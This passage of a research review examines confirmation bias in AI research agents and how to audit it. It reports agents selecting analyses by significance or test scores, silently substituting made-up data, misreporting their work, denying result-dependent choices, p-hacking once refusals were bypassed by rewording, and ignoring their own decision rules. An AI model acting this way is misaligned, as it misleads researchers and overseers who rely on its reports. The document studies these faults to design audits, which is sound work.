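This finding was the opposite of what the user seemed to want. When the team reran the agent on the full data, it chose the same analysis in 13 of 20 runs with the original request and in 11 of 20 when the request came from opponents of immigration. So the agent selected for significance and, as far as 40 runs can show, not for the user's opinion. In safety research, selecting for significance can also favor the user's opinion, because the user's hypothesis is usually that an effect exists.

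The reverse case is more troubling. Suppose an assistant always picks a scoring model that is lenient towards vague lies, because its user hopes the training method works. It makes the same choice on every subsample, so the multiplier is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. Replay misses this bias towards the user because it detects only choices that depend on the results.

The second study used data that the economists David Card and Alan Krueger collected from 410 fast-food restaurants when New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. The team asked GPT-6-Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" among defensible analyses. It reported that the rise had added about three full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. In nearly 3,000 replays, it chose this analysis 12.6% of the time on favourable subsamples and 7.2% on the others. The multiplier was 1.72, which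 raised the p-value to 0.043, with an upper bound of 0.052. The team's cautious test uses that upper bound, so it no longer rejects the null hypothesis.

A reviewer would probably not have noticed anything wrong. GPT-6.1-Sol checked the replays' analyses for major errors, without seeing their results, and passed 98.5% of them.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved very differently on the same task. It chose its original analysis in about 90% of replays in both groups, giving a multiplier of 1.00, and in 97% of replays it did not lead with the most statistically compelling result. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but disguising the data hardly changed the multiplier. However, the same model reported significant findings in 74% of the trials with no effect, so a good record on one task is a poor reason to skip the check on another.

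### What the method takes for granted

The correction requires the user to choose the instructions without looking at the data. Suppose a researcher reads a disappointing first report and asks the agent to leave out evasive replies. Rerunning the agent with the new instructions measures the agent's selection but not the researcher's, and users routinely revise their requests. A team could rerun the agent with the first request instead, but the result would then apply to an analysis that nobody intends to report.

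The agent's behaviour must also be stable in two ways. It has to return to the same analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely after a request such as "find me something interesting". It also has to select about as strongly on the subsamples as on the full data. An effect that stands out in 2,000 records may not be noticeable in 200, which leaves the agent with fewer striking results to select. Running more replays cannot fix that mismatch. The theory assumes that each subsample is a very small part of the data, yet the immigration study used 16 of the 46 countries, over a third. The simulations with free agents used subsamples of a tenth of the data, so they support that study only indirectly.

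Gunsilius and colleagues call another of their assumptions "Trust your agent". The saved program must match the agent's description of it, and the agent must judge correctly whether two analyses match. In the minimum-wage study, they used a stronger model for the matching. Replay would still not correct a coding error that favours the hypothesis, and someone would have to find it in the code or the logs.

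The original p-value must also be valid for an analysis fixed in advance. This condition fails if the test prompts are near-copies of each other but the program treats them as independent.

Finally, replays take time and money. In some of the team's experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that a similar agent run cost $1.68. At that price, 240 replays would cost about $400, and the 3,000 for the minimum-wage study would cost about $5,000.

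### Changing the prompt instead of the data

Miao and colleagues use repeated runs to answer a different question. They keep the data fixed and vary the agent's instructions, a method they call the agentic bootstrap. For each question, a language model writes several personas. On immigration and welfare, one believed that immigration reduces support for welfare, one believed the opposite, and one had no stated belief. Twenty agents with each persona tried about 100 analyses apiece. After a review for major errors, 4,392 analyses remained. A reported result *t*₀ then gets an m-value, which measures how extreme it is among them:

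$$m=2\min\{P(T\le t_0),\;P(T\ge t_0)\}$$

where *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the collection. An m-value of 0.03 means that only about 3% of the analyses gave a result as extreme.

The team calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human research teams who had studied the same question. If the human teams had picked at random from the agents' collection, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual figure was 13.5%, and among the statistically significant results it was 40%. The collection cost about $100, and anyone can reuse it to check another claim about the same data.

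An m-value depends on which personas are used. Adding a more extreme persona shifts the collection and makes an extreme result look more ordinary. Gunsilius and colleagues also found that the personas have lost their effect on newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they reproduced the original finding that agents tend to report what their persona believes, but no agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in its persona's direction. They then calculated an m-value for GPT-6-Luna's finding on support for the unemployed, using runs with three versions of the request. It was an unremarkable 0.23, even though replay had detected selection.

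The two methods measure different things, so that comparison doesn't show that replay is better. An analysis can be typical of what agents try and still have been reported because of its p-value. The assistant that always picks a lenient scoring model is the opposite case. Its multiplier is 1, but its result will have a low m-value if most other defensible scoring models show a smaller drop in deception. Miao and colleagues suggest using their method for evaluations of AI models, where the conclusion can depend on the benchmark or the metric. Their method may be more useful than replay for this report's problem, provided the runs vary the scoring models and prompt formats directly rather than through personas.

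### Replay when each run trains a model

Both teams were thinking of analysts with a fixed dataset. A safety researcher who has stored a model's answers to a set of prompts is in much the same position and can rerun the agent on subsamples of the prompts without training anything. The set would have to be large, because a tenth of 400 prompts is 40, far too few to reliably detect an 8-point fall in deception.

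A claim about a training method is harder to check, because the results also vary with the training seed. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, therefore treat the training run, not the test item, as the unit of evidence. If each method *g* has *n*<sub>g</sub> runs, and each run has its own test items, the variance of the measured difference between two methods is

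$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta)=\sum_{g}\frac{\sigma_g^2+\bar v_g}{n_g}$$

Here *σ*² is the variation between runs and *v̄* is the noise from having a limited number of test items. Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. Knopov's earlier comparison of two training methods used two runs per method. According to the new analysis, such an experiment had about a 3% chance of showing that the methods were practically equal. Reaching 80% would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical.

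Few experiments have that many runs, and one with only three leaves almost nothing to subsample. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports that comparisons of ways to train language models from scratch rarely include independent repeats, and cites comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that used one run per method. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used three runs per method and points out that an exact rank test then cannot return a p-value below 0.10, however clear the difference. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe and different seeds, and the spread between those runs exceeded the effect of every change it tested. It estimated that confirming its largest effect would take about 11 runs of each version, and a smaller one about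 40, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

A lab could avoid this by training a bank of models once and reusing it. Knopov and Shvai tested their formula partly on a public collection of a thousand small image classifiers that differ in their seeds. A safety lab could train 50 models with its method and 50 without, then let the agent and all its replays analyse subsets of them without training any more. This doesn't work if the agent also decides how to train the models.

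Agents that invent training methods, like those of Chen and colleagues, would have to train new models in every replay. At about $4 an hour, one 48-hour run costs roughly $190, so 240 replays would cost about $46,000. Even then, an agent would seldom arrive at the same method twice, so the correction would usually be unavailable. Retesting the chosen method once, on new prompts and with several new seeds, is much cheaper and doesn't depend on the agent behaving the same way each time. Replay is more useful for evidence that nobody can produce again, such as usage records for a model its developer has withdrawn.

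## The view that the whole research record should be audited

On this view, reviewers of automated research should read the code and the trace log as well as the paper, because a lean towards the user's hypothesis shows up there. The trace log is the full record of a run's steps, tool calls, code and intermediate results. If an agent tries 12 versions of a training method and reports one, the other 11 appear only in the log. Reading the log also takes much less work than replay, which needs hundreds of new runs to find out how an agent selects its results. At present, reviewers often don't have access to these records. Of 24 research systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* surveyed, 83% came with public code but only 38% with random seeds or logs.

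### Four faults in two research systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Newer systems have replaced both, so the paper's exact rates are out of date.

A system might remember published results on a familiar task, so the team invented a new one. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether the row is acceptable, for instance "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The system has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the team controlled the rule, the data and the errors in the labels, it could test for one fault at a time.

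The first fault was choosing easy benchmarks. The team gave each system 20 datasets of graded difficulty, with random names and in shuffled order, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest of five tiers 47% of the time when it was shown the best previous score on each dataset, and 18% when it wasn't.

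The team randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels to catch systems that peeked at test data, since a legitimate method could then score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked, but The AI Scientist v2 scored 97% or more in four of 20 runs after replacing the supplied data with a small sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data this way in two runs, with much less effect on its scores, and its papers didn't mention the replacement.

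To test for the third fault, picking a flattering metric, the team supplied two equally reasonable measures of accuracy and added label errors that lowered one of them. Neither system consistently favoured the higher score. When the instructions listed the shape-based measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it was the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 often reported something other than these two measures.

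The last fault is the closest to an assistant confirming its user's hypothesis. A careful researcher chooses between versions of a method by their scores on training data and on validation data set aside for that purpose, and uses the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five finished attempts from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the best attempt was best on every score. They then reversed the order of the test scores without changing the others. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same attempts.

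| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems therefore took the test scores into account when choosing what to report. An attempt that does badly in training but very well on the test should raise suspicion, yet The AI Scientist v2 chose that attempt about half the time.

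### How much the log helps an auditor

Luo and colleagues then asked another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find these faults. For each fault, Gemini judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. When a fault was rare, the team planted it in the code and the logs. Gemini saw either the paper alone or the paper with its log and code.

| Fault | Correct verdicts | Faults caught | False alarms |
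|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% → 80% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misused metric | 49% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% → 70% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 51% → 74% | 47% → 78% | 44% → 30% |

*The first figure is for the paper alone and the second for the paper, log and code.*

With only the paper, the auditor did no better than chance. The full record raised its accuracy to 74%, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the log from that of the code. For the fault of selection by test score, the full record doubled the share of cases caught but did not reduce false alarms. The published prompt for that fault ends with a question about data leakage, apparently a copying error, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat.

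A clean verdict from this auditor is weak evidence. A project with selected results would pass a third of the time, so the claim "this project did not select" has a severity of only 0.67. An accusation can be weaker still. If one project in ten selects its results, the probability that an accused project did so is

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.67}{0.1\times 0.67+0.9\times 0.27}\approx 0.22$$

If half of all projects do, it rises to 0.71.

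More recent auditors do better, at least on easier faults. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from a research agent's report on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. GPT-5.6-Sol then looked for the false ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of the claims it flagged that were false, was 0.97 with the agent's log and 0.27 with the report alone. The team also gave eight people an hour each to find planted errors in another paper. The four who had only the paper and code found 0.25 errors on average, while the four who could also question an auditing agent with access to the log found 3.5.

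These planted errors contradict the log, so an auditor can find them by comparing the report with it. Selection is harder to find because every reported number matches the log. One error in the study resembled selection. It removed the report's warning that the same data was used both to choose the model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this error, although the evidence was still in the log, scattered across several experiments.

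*RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) audited 300 runs by six combinations of current models and agent software. It found an average of 13 integrity violations per run, and only one run had none. More than half of the violations were reports that misdescribed the work or overstated the result. In one case, an agent had checked how often its procedure would choose the same image classifiers on resampled data. Its report put the figure above 90% for the core set of three classifiers, but the logged figures for the three were 95%, 62.5% and 55%. The agent had also added a fourth classifier and never repeated the check.

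The count covers much more than confirmation, including wrong citations and broken time limits. The team also left test answers within the agents' reach to see which agents would use them. On 60 other runs that experts had labelled, 87% of the auditor's findings matched an expert's, and the auditor found 83% of the violations the experts had marked.

### When the user asks for a favourable result

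A log that includes the user's messages also records selection by the user, which replay can't measure.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens at Meta. In an A/B test, a company shows each of two randomly chosen groups a different version of a product and compares their responses. Meta's agent helps staff retrieve and interpret the results. The model chooses which procedures to run, and ordinary code computes every number.

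Some staff asked the agent whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the new version had a statistically significant effect. Others said their result would become significant without a certain date, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to drop that date. In some sessions the agent complied, for example by recommending that the user remove readings from unfavourable days. Daley and colleagues don't give a rate, so it is unclear how common this was.

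The first request is enough to produce a false finding. If a product change has no effect, the chance that at least one of four separate weeks shows a significant difference is about 19%. A 28-day experiment contains 22 overlapping seven-day periods, which makes the chance higher. The agent can search them in seconds, which once took an analyst hours. Computing the numbers with code doesn't prevent the false finding, because each number is correct for the period it covers.

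Meta now audits completed sessions. It looks for requests and proposed analyses that search metrics or time periods for a significant result, exclude data after the fact, or extend an experiment after someone has seen its results. Staff may look anywhere while debugging, but a decision to launch should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed before the experiment began. Daley and colleagues don't report how many bad requests the audit catches.

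In safety research, the equivalent would be "is there a set of prompts on which our method reduces deception?" or "find a good reason to leave out the evasive replies". A good reason may exist, since some replies are unusable. The problem is that the user wanted to leave them out before having a reason. Readers can't see this from a paper that gives only the reason, but they can from a session log.

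### A register of hypotheses

The order is easier to check if the agent has to write down what it expects. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built software for this called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent keeps a register and has to follow four steps for each hypothesis:

1. It states the hypothesis, an observation that the hypothesis predicts, and the probability that the hypothesis is true, with a reason.
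2. It runs its tests with whatever tools it has.
3. It attaches each piece of evidence, marks it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and states a new probability. For computations and analyses, the probability changes only if the agent certifies that the method and the result are sound. Otherwise the evidence stays in the register without affecting the probability.
4. It gives a verdict. The software allows "supported" only at a probability of 0.8 or more and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. The agent can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further, but has to say why.

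An agent may refine or merge hypotheses only once those hypotheses have evidence or a verdict. The software never overwrites an entry, and it links each entry to the previous one with a hash, so later tampering would be detectable.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions from materials science. An agent had to work out which crystal structures a particular simulation model favours in a family of compounds, and why. They compared GPT-5.5 under the protocol with GPT-5.5 as an ordinary planning agent, using three runs of each. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. Under the protocol, the agent updated a belief after new evidence 78% of the time.

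Part of this contrast comes from the study's design, because only one of the agents had a tool for recording beliefs. The protocol clearly changed the record, but the study did not measure whether it led to more accurate conclusions. In one run, a textbook explanation started at a probability of 0.50 and fell to 0.14, and the idea that replaced it fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Both failures are in the register, but an ordinary paper could easily have left them out. With GPT-5.5, every hypothesis either received a verdict or was shelved. GPT-4.1, a weaker model, abandoned all three of its hypotheses in one run without attaching any evidence.

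The protocol is least convincing for hypotheses the agent already believes. Across the three research questions, every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well or may not have tested them severely. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. An assistant that defers to its user would probably also give the user's hypothesis a high starting probability.

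The agent also certifies its own evidence, so it could accept favourable results and reject unfavourable ones. But the register keeps the rejected evidence, so an auditor can check whether the agent rejected one kind more often than the other.

### An audit for an automated safety pipeline

The pipeline that Chen and colleagues built to reduce deception and other bad behaviour already has some of the parts needed to audit the whole research record. It freezes each agent's short paper on its method before any results exist, and later publishes the paper unchanged with the score. One monitor checks the code against the rules, another checks that the code matches the paper, and the evaluator scores only approved code. After the run, another monitor reads every log.

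These checks target cheating. The short paper isn't required to include a prediction, so they can't detect an agent dropping one. An audit for confirmation could extend the pipeline as follows.

1. Before the first result, the agent registers its hypothesis, the rival explanations, a probability for each, and the result it predicts for every test. It also lists the methods, metrics and scoring models it may try. *ProbeAudit* (2026) asks for a similar declaration, because a log that contains only the winning option can't show whether the choice was justified or lucky.
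2. The surrounding software keeps the log, in a file that the agent can't edit. It saves every user message, tool call, code version, seed, checkpoint, scoring instruction, excluded reply and result. It also records each time the agent or the user sees a test score.
3. Ordinary code compares the log with the report and counts what is missing. It also checks that every number in the report appears in the file the report cites.
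4. An auditing model reads the log in segments and answers fixed questions. Siow and colleagues ask, for example, whether an abandoned plan had finished results that the report omits, and whether unfavourable results reach the summary. The auditor can also label reasoning steps, as Ríos-García and colleagues did, and look for requests of the kind Meta found.
5. A second model, from a different developer, checks each finding and searches for omissions. This model should be a strong one. When Siow and colleagues replaced theirs with a weaker one, the share of expert-labelled violations they found fell from 83% to 54%.
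6. The testers plant faults in copies of finished records and mix them with clean copies to see what the auditors catch.
7. Someone outside the project reads the confirmed findings, every dropped prediction, and a random sample of segments that no model flagged.

For a project on deception, the third step might produce these counts:

| Count | Invented example | Reason to look closer |
|---|---|---|
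| Training variants tried and reported | 12 and 1 | The severity of "some reduction" falls from 0.995 to 0.94. |
| Predictions registered and reported | 9 and 6 | The three missing predictions all failed. |
| Scoring models tried and reported | 4 and 1 | The reported one shows the largest fall in deception. |
| Code reviews after bad and good results | 14 and 2 | Errors that help the hypothesis are more likely to survive. |
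| Unfavourable and favourable evidence rejected | 5 of 8 and 1 of 10 | The agent may be applying a stricter standard to bad news. |
| Uses of the held-out prompts | 3 | The plan allowed one. |

The first count is a minimum, because it leaves out the analyses that only replay can reveal.

The third and fourth steps catch different errors. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an automatic check that traced reported numbers to their sources. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log, but none of the 25 reports whose results file and log contained the same wrong result. An auditing model flagged 23 of those 25.

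The faults planted in the sixth step should resemble the errors an assistant makes when it confirms its user's hypothesis. Testers could delete an unfavourable run from the report, remove a warning, or add a reason, written after the scores came in, for excluding replies. An auditor that catches all 20 planted faults could still miss up to 14% of such faults, at 95% confidence. Dong found real defects in some supposedly clean test items, so a person should check the clean copies first.

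The testers can also check the research agent directly. They can give it null data, reverse its test scores as Luo and colleagues did, or reverse the evidence itself and see whether the conclusion changes, as *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) does.

The audit should go to whoever relies on the result, such as the person deciding whether to release a model, as well as to the researcher who asked for it. At the video company Kuaishou, Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026) sort an agent's claims after each run into repairs to act on, warnings, and findings to withhold (*From Trajectories to Evidence*). A safety team could sort any claim whose failed predictions are missing from the record in the same way.

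An auditor can also work during the run and give the agent feedback. When Siow and colleagues tried this on 60 runs, the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. Much of the improvement was in citations and descriptions of the work, which are easier to correct at the end than a biased choice of experiments.

### Reasons that never reach the log

A log contains an agent's actions but not always its reasons. One of Chen and colleagues' agents wrote openly that resubmitting the same model was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". But in the immigration study by Gunsilius and colleagues, the agent denied in its log that its choice depended on the results, and replay suggested that it did. Auditors should give more weight to the order of events than to the agent's explanation of them.

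An audit that counts rejected alternatives can miss some biased choices. If an assistant uses a lenient scoring model from the start, the log contains no rejected alternatives. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) makes the same point about a biased benchmark, which a log can record accurately without showing that it is biased. A user can also keep analyses out of the audited log by running them in a separate session.

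### Auditors with the same blind spots

In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed the suspicious logs. A model might miss the same problems in another copy's work that it would miss in its own.

Dong's study gives some evidence on whether auditors favour their own developer's models. It used programs written by a small Anthropic model. Over eight readings, an OpenAI auditor flagged 30% of the defective programs, about 26 percentage points more than a stronger Anthropic model did. But it also flagged 16% of the correct programs, compared with 3% for the Anthropic model. When Dong counted minor warnings as well as serious ones, the Anthropic model flagged more of the defective programs, so it seems to have detected many of the defects but rated them as minor. The two models also ran with different sampling settings, so this isn't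 a clean test of favouritism.

Using several developers' models doesn't guarantee independent judgements. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), auditor models from three developers agreed on all 120 verdicts, every one of them "clean". The same models reliably caught obvious cheating in earlier runs, so their agreement is good evidence that the agents weren't cheating in obvious ways, but much weaker evidence about subtle selection.

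In Dong's study, the first three groups of auditors missed 57 of 110 defective programs in every reading. Two models later judged that for 44 of these, the task description left unclear what the program should do. "Deception" is often defined just as loosely. If nobody has said whether misleading omissions count as deception, a whole panel of auditors may fail to object when an agent doesn't count them.

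### More material than people can read

Half of the runs that Siow and colleagues audited had 185 or more tool calls, and the longest had 2,816. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that it takes substantial review just to determine which of an agent's approaches worked, failed or were abandoned.

Extra readings by a model find more faults but also raise more false alarms. Dong's OpenAI auditor caught 11% of the defective programs in one reading and 30% in eight. At the 27% false-alarm rate that Luo and colleagues measured for selection, an audit of Chen and colleagues' 1,601 methods would raise more than 400 false alarms if every method were clean. A person who spent half an hour on each would need over 200 hours to clear them. Counts made by ordinary code take so little computation that they can be run on every project, and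 people can then read the logs with the largest gaps between what the agent ran and what it reported.

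## Whether confirmation enters in the search, the estimates or the conclusion

Knowing where confirmation enters helps an auditor who can read only a few logs choose which part of a project to read first. The point of entry also affects the choice of remedy. Seeking refutation mainly changes the search, a plan fixed in advance limits the estimates and the conclusion, and replay measures only the choice among estimates. An audit can cover every stage. In 2026, several teams ran experiments on these stages separately.

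### Search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how a user's wrong hypothesis affects an agent's search. They wrote 200 small collections of short documents about invented people and works, so that a model could not answer from memory. Each collection came with a question, such as who wrote a set of tables. Three first-hand records named the true author, three later records named someone else, and the rest were irrelevant. An agent had eight steps to run keyword searches, which each returned up to three titles and snippets, or to open documents in full. Some agents received only the question. For others, the user also stated a belief that the wrong person was the author, said they were unsure, and asked the agent to check.

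The team tested ten models and left one out of this comparison because too many of its responses were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no detectable accuracy when the user suggested the wrong name. The other six did, at different steps:

| Model | Accuracy lost | Found counter-evidence | Opened it | Still wrong after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 points | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
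| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 points | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34 points | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 22 points | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21 points | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 points | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |

*The first figure is without a suggested answer and the second with a wrong one. The last column counts incorrect answers that mention the wrong name.*

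The two GPT models' errors came from their search queries. When the user suggested a wrong name, Luna included it in 79% of its searches, up from 14%, and Sol in 68%, up from 15%. The search tool then mostly returned documents that supported the name. Sol weighed evidence well when it found it, never choosing the wrong author in the 66 runs where it opened a document naming the right one. Searching for the suggested name is a positive test in Klayman and Ha's sense, and here it was unlikely to find a record naming someone else. Xiao and Yu note that their tool ranks documents by matching words, so they can't distinguish a preference for supporting evidence from repetition of the user's words.

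Qwen3-Next usually had the counter-evidence in its results but often didn't open it. The last three models opened it nearly as often as before but gave more wrong answers. MiniMax was the worst of these, naming the wrong author in 45% of the runs where it had opened evidence for the right one.

The team then told some of the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. Sol regained 40 of the 42 points it had lost, Luna 30 of 44, and Qwen3-Next 23 of 34. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more counter-evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it used the evidence. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became 10.5 points less accurate. A second instruction, to open a source for each candidate the agent had seen, helped Sol and Luna only about half as much, perhaps because an agent that has seen one candidate can follow it without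 searching further.

These tests were exploratory and covered only six models, but they are good evidence that assistants should be built to look for evidence against a hypothesis when the fault lies in the search. Adding a single sentence fixed most of the problem in the two models that had searched worst. For an agent like MiniMax, more counter-evidence doesn't help, and a researcher has to check the agent's conclusion against the documents it opened. The researcher can tell from the log which of these faults an agent has.

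A user's hypothesis can also help. When the user suggested the right name, accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points. Asking the agent to state its own hypothesis first had smaller and less consistent effects. The agents may have trusted the user, which is reasonable when the user knows the subject, so the experiment can't show that they were biased towards confirmation as such.

An agent can also acquire a hypothesis from whatever it reads first. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of two search results and found that agents gave the wrong answer 8 to 66 percentage points more often when the document supporting it was listed first. The order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models when they received all the evidence in one prompt. Steps already taken on a task had a similar effect. After ten steps along a dead end, Qwen3-Next changed direction in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after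 ten irrelevant steps of the same length. Seven other models also changed direction less often, by 4 to 17 points. Whether the agent believed the earlier steps were its own made no detectable difference.

A researcher could therefore have one agent collect the evidence, then give it all at once to a second agent to answer the question without the first agent's history. Xiao and Yu didn't test this arrangement. The models that received all the evidence also had an easier task, because they didn't have to find or open anything.

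### Estimates

Asher and colleagues (2026) asked whether pressure from a user changes the estimates an agent produces. In 640 sessions, two coding agents reanalysed the data from four published political-science studies that had found little or no effect. Each request was either neutral or leaned towards a particular result, and came with one of four instructions that pressed for significance to different degrees. If the team divided the sessions evenly, each combination of agent, dataset, request and instruction had ten sessions.

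*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary wording, even when the user asked outright for a significant result. The agents refused such requests as scientific misconduct. However, a reworded request got past the refusals, and both agents then searched systematically through specifications (combinations of variables, samples and statistical methods). The estimates grew most where the study's design left the most choices open.

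The refusals are a weak safeguard because they depend on how the user phrases the request. Limiting the choices left open in the analysis works regardless of phrasing, which is the best evidence here for deciding on the analysis in advance.

The stable estimates need not conflict with the null-data results of Gunsilius and colleagues, whose agents reported significant effects in more than half of trials without any pressure. Those agents could pick any of nine outcomes to write about, whereas the question in a published study is already fixed. Safety researchers often leave both the outcome and the analysis open.

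### Conclusion

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues separate the estimates from the conclusion in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026, also listed as *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*). The design layer consists of choices about measurement, samples and models. In the verdict layer, the analyst turns the estimates into a statement about the hypothesis. The verdict layer includes decision rules, such as one agent's rule to declare support if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant.

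The distinction matters for people too. In an earlier project, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

Alizadeh and colleagues gave this task to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did 20 runs with a neutral request. Claude Code estimated about 53 models per run and Codex about 18, while a sample of the human teams averaged 16. In all three groups, most estimates were indistinguishable from zero.

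In another 20 runs per agent, the request began with a statement that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimate hardly moved. Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis in 5 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3. Claude Code also included more countries and Codex used more elaborate models, but no individual change in method was large enough to rule out chance.

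This result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the change in Claude Code's rate of support runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. The experiment rules out a complete reversal, but a stated belief could still raise the rate of support by 20 or 30 points.

In the third condition, the team told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Meta's staff made some very similar requests about A/B tests.

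| | Neutral request | Told to find support |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | | |
| Runs that support the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Estimates that are negative and significant | 19% | 26% |
| Plans that contain a decision rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Conclusions that quote a rule from the plan | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| **Codex** | | |
| Runs that support the hypothesis | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
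| Estimates that are negative and significant | 23% | 25% |
| Plans that contain a decision rule | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's conclusions supporting the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates changed little. Checking only the estimates would have missed most of the instruction's effect. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to Claude Code leaving out its decision rule rather than loosening it. Of the 12 plans without a rule in this condition, at least 10 led to a conclusion of support. Only three runs softened a standard, one of them by counting a p-value of 0.10 as support.

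Judging by the reported numbers, leaving the rule out of the plan is only part of the explanation. Since 18 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis, at least 6 of the 8 runs that included a rule must have supported it too. With the neutral request, none of the 11 runs that included a rule supported it. Codex wrote no rules under the neutral request and still seldom found support. The larger change was in the conclusions, where Claude Code stopped quoting the rules it had written, so an agent can evidently ignore its own rule.

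Runs produced about 53 estimates each, and 19% of these were negative and significant, so even a neutral run contained roughly ten results that fit the hypothesis. An agent told to pick supportive results could do so without producing new ones. Part of what looks like a change in interpretation may therefore be selection among estimates, which comparing all the estimates would not reveal.

Both readings support using a decision rule that the researcher fixes in advance and ordinary code applies to every estimate listed in the plan. An audit can catch the same fault afterwards with little work, since the auditor only has to compare the rule in the plan with the last page of the report. Telling Claude Code to look for refutation wouldn't have helped much here, because most of the estimates it had already found didn't support the hypothesis.

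The result comes from one agent, Claude Code, given one explicit instruction on one question. The stated belief, which is closer to what a researcher would normally write, had no clear effect. Gunsilius et al. and Miao et al. also used the immigration question, so a good deal of the evidence about AI analysts depends on a single dispute in political sociology.

### When the agent knows the expected answer

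A companion study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), tests a simpler task, in which an agent reruns a published study's code and reports the numbers. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks drawn from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Ten tasks lack necessary data or code, so the right answer is that the result can't be reproduced. The team ran every task three times with Claude Code and Codex, using older models than in the immigration study.

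The researchers first supplied only the code and data, with the names of the study and its authors removed. They then added the published paper, and finally an instruction to choose defensible approaches that came closest to the paper's results.

| | Code and data only | Paper added | Paper and instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93% | 95% | 94% |
| Claude Code, impossible tasks | 100% | 63% | 70% |
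| Codex, all tasks | 62% | 65% | 74% |
| Codex, impossible tasks | 100% | 90% | 60% |

*Share of correct answers.*

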